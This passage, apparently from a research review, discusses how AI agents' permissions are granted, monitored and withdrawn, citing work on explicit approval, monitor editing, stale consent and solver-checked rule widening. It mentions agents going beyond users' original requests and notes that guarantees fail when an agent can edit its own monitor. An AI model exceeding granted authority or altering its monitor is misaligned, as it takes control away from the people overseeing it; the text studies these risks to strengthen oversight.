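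The case for human authority depends on who is entitled to grant a permission. The shop owns the money, so it should set the rule about who may receive it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) accordingly proposes that an agent's constraints change only through explicit approval. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proves that an agent can't expand its own authority if only a higher authority outside the agent's control changes the monitor. The proof doesn't cover an agent that can edit its monitor, even one that behaves well.

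However, approval protects the shop only if the person understands what they approve. Siu and colleagues found that people leaned towards approving weak rules, and users who asked to be consulted still let agents go beyond their original requests. Approval also goes out of date. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and permissions between tasks, found almost no mechanisms for withdrawing a permission once the consent behind it has lapsed. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

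Both objections have less force if people review only the changes that widen what an agent may do, which were a small share of the updates in Progent's tests. A change to an LTLf rule needs review if the new formula doesn't imply the old one, which a solver can check. The first version of a rule has no earlier formula to compare with, so someone at the shop would still have to judge it, preferably by looking at a few short runs that it accepts and a few that it rejects.
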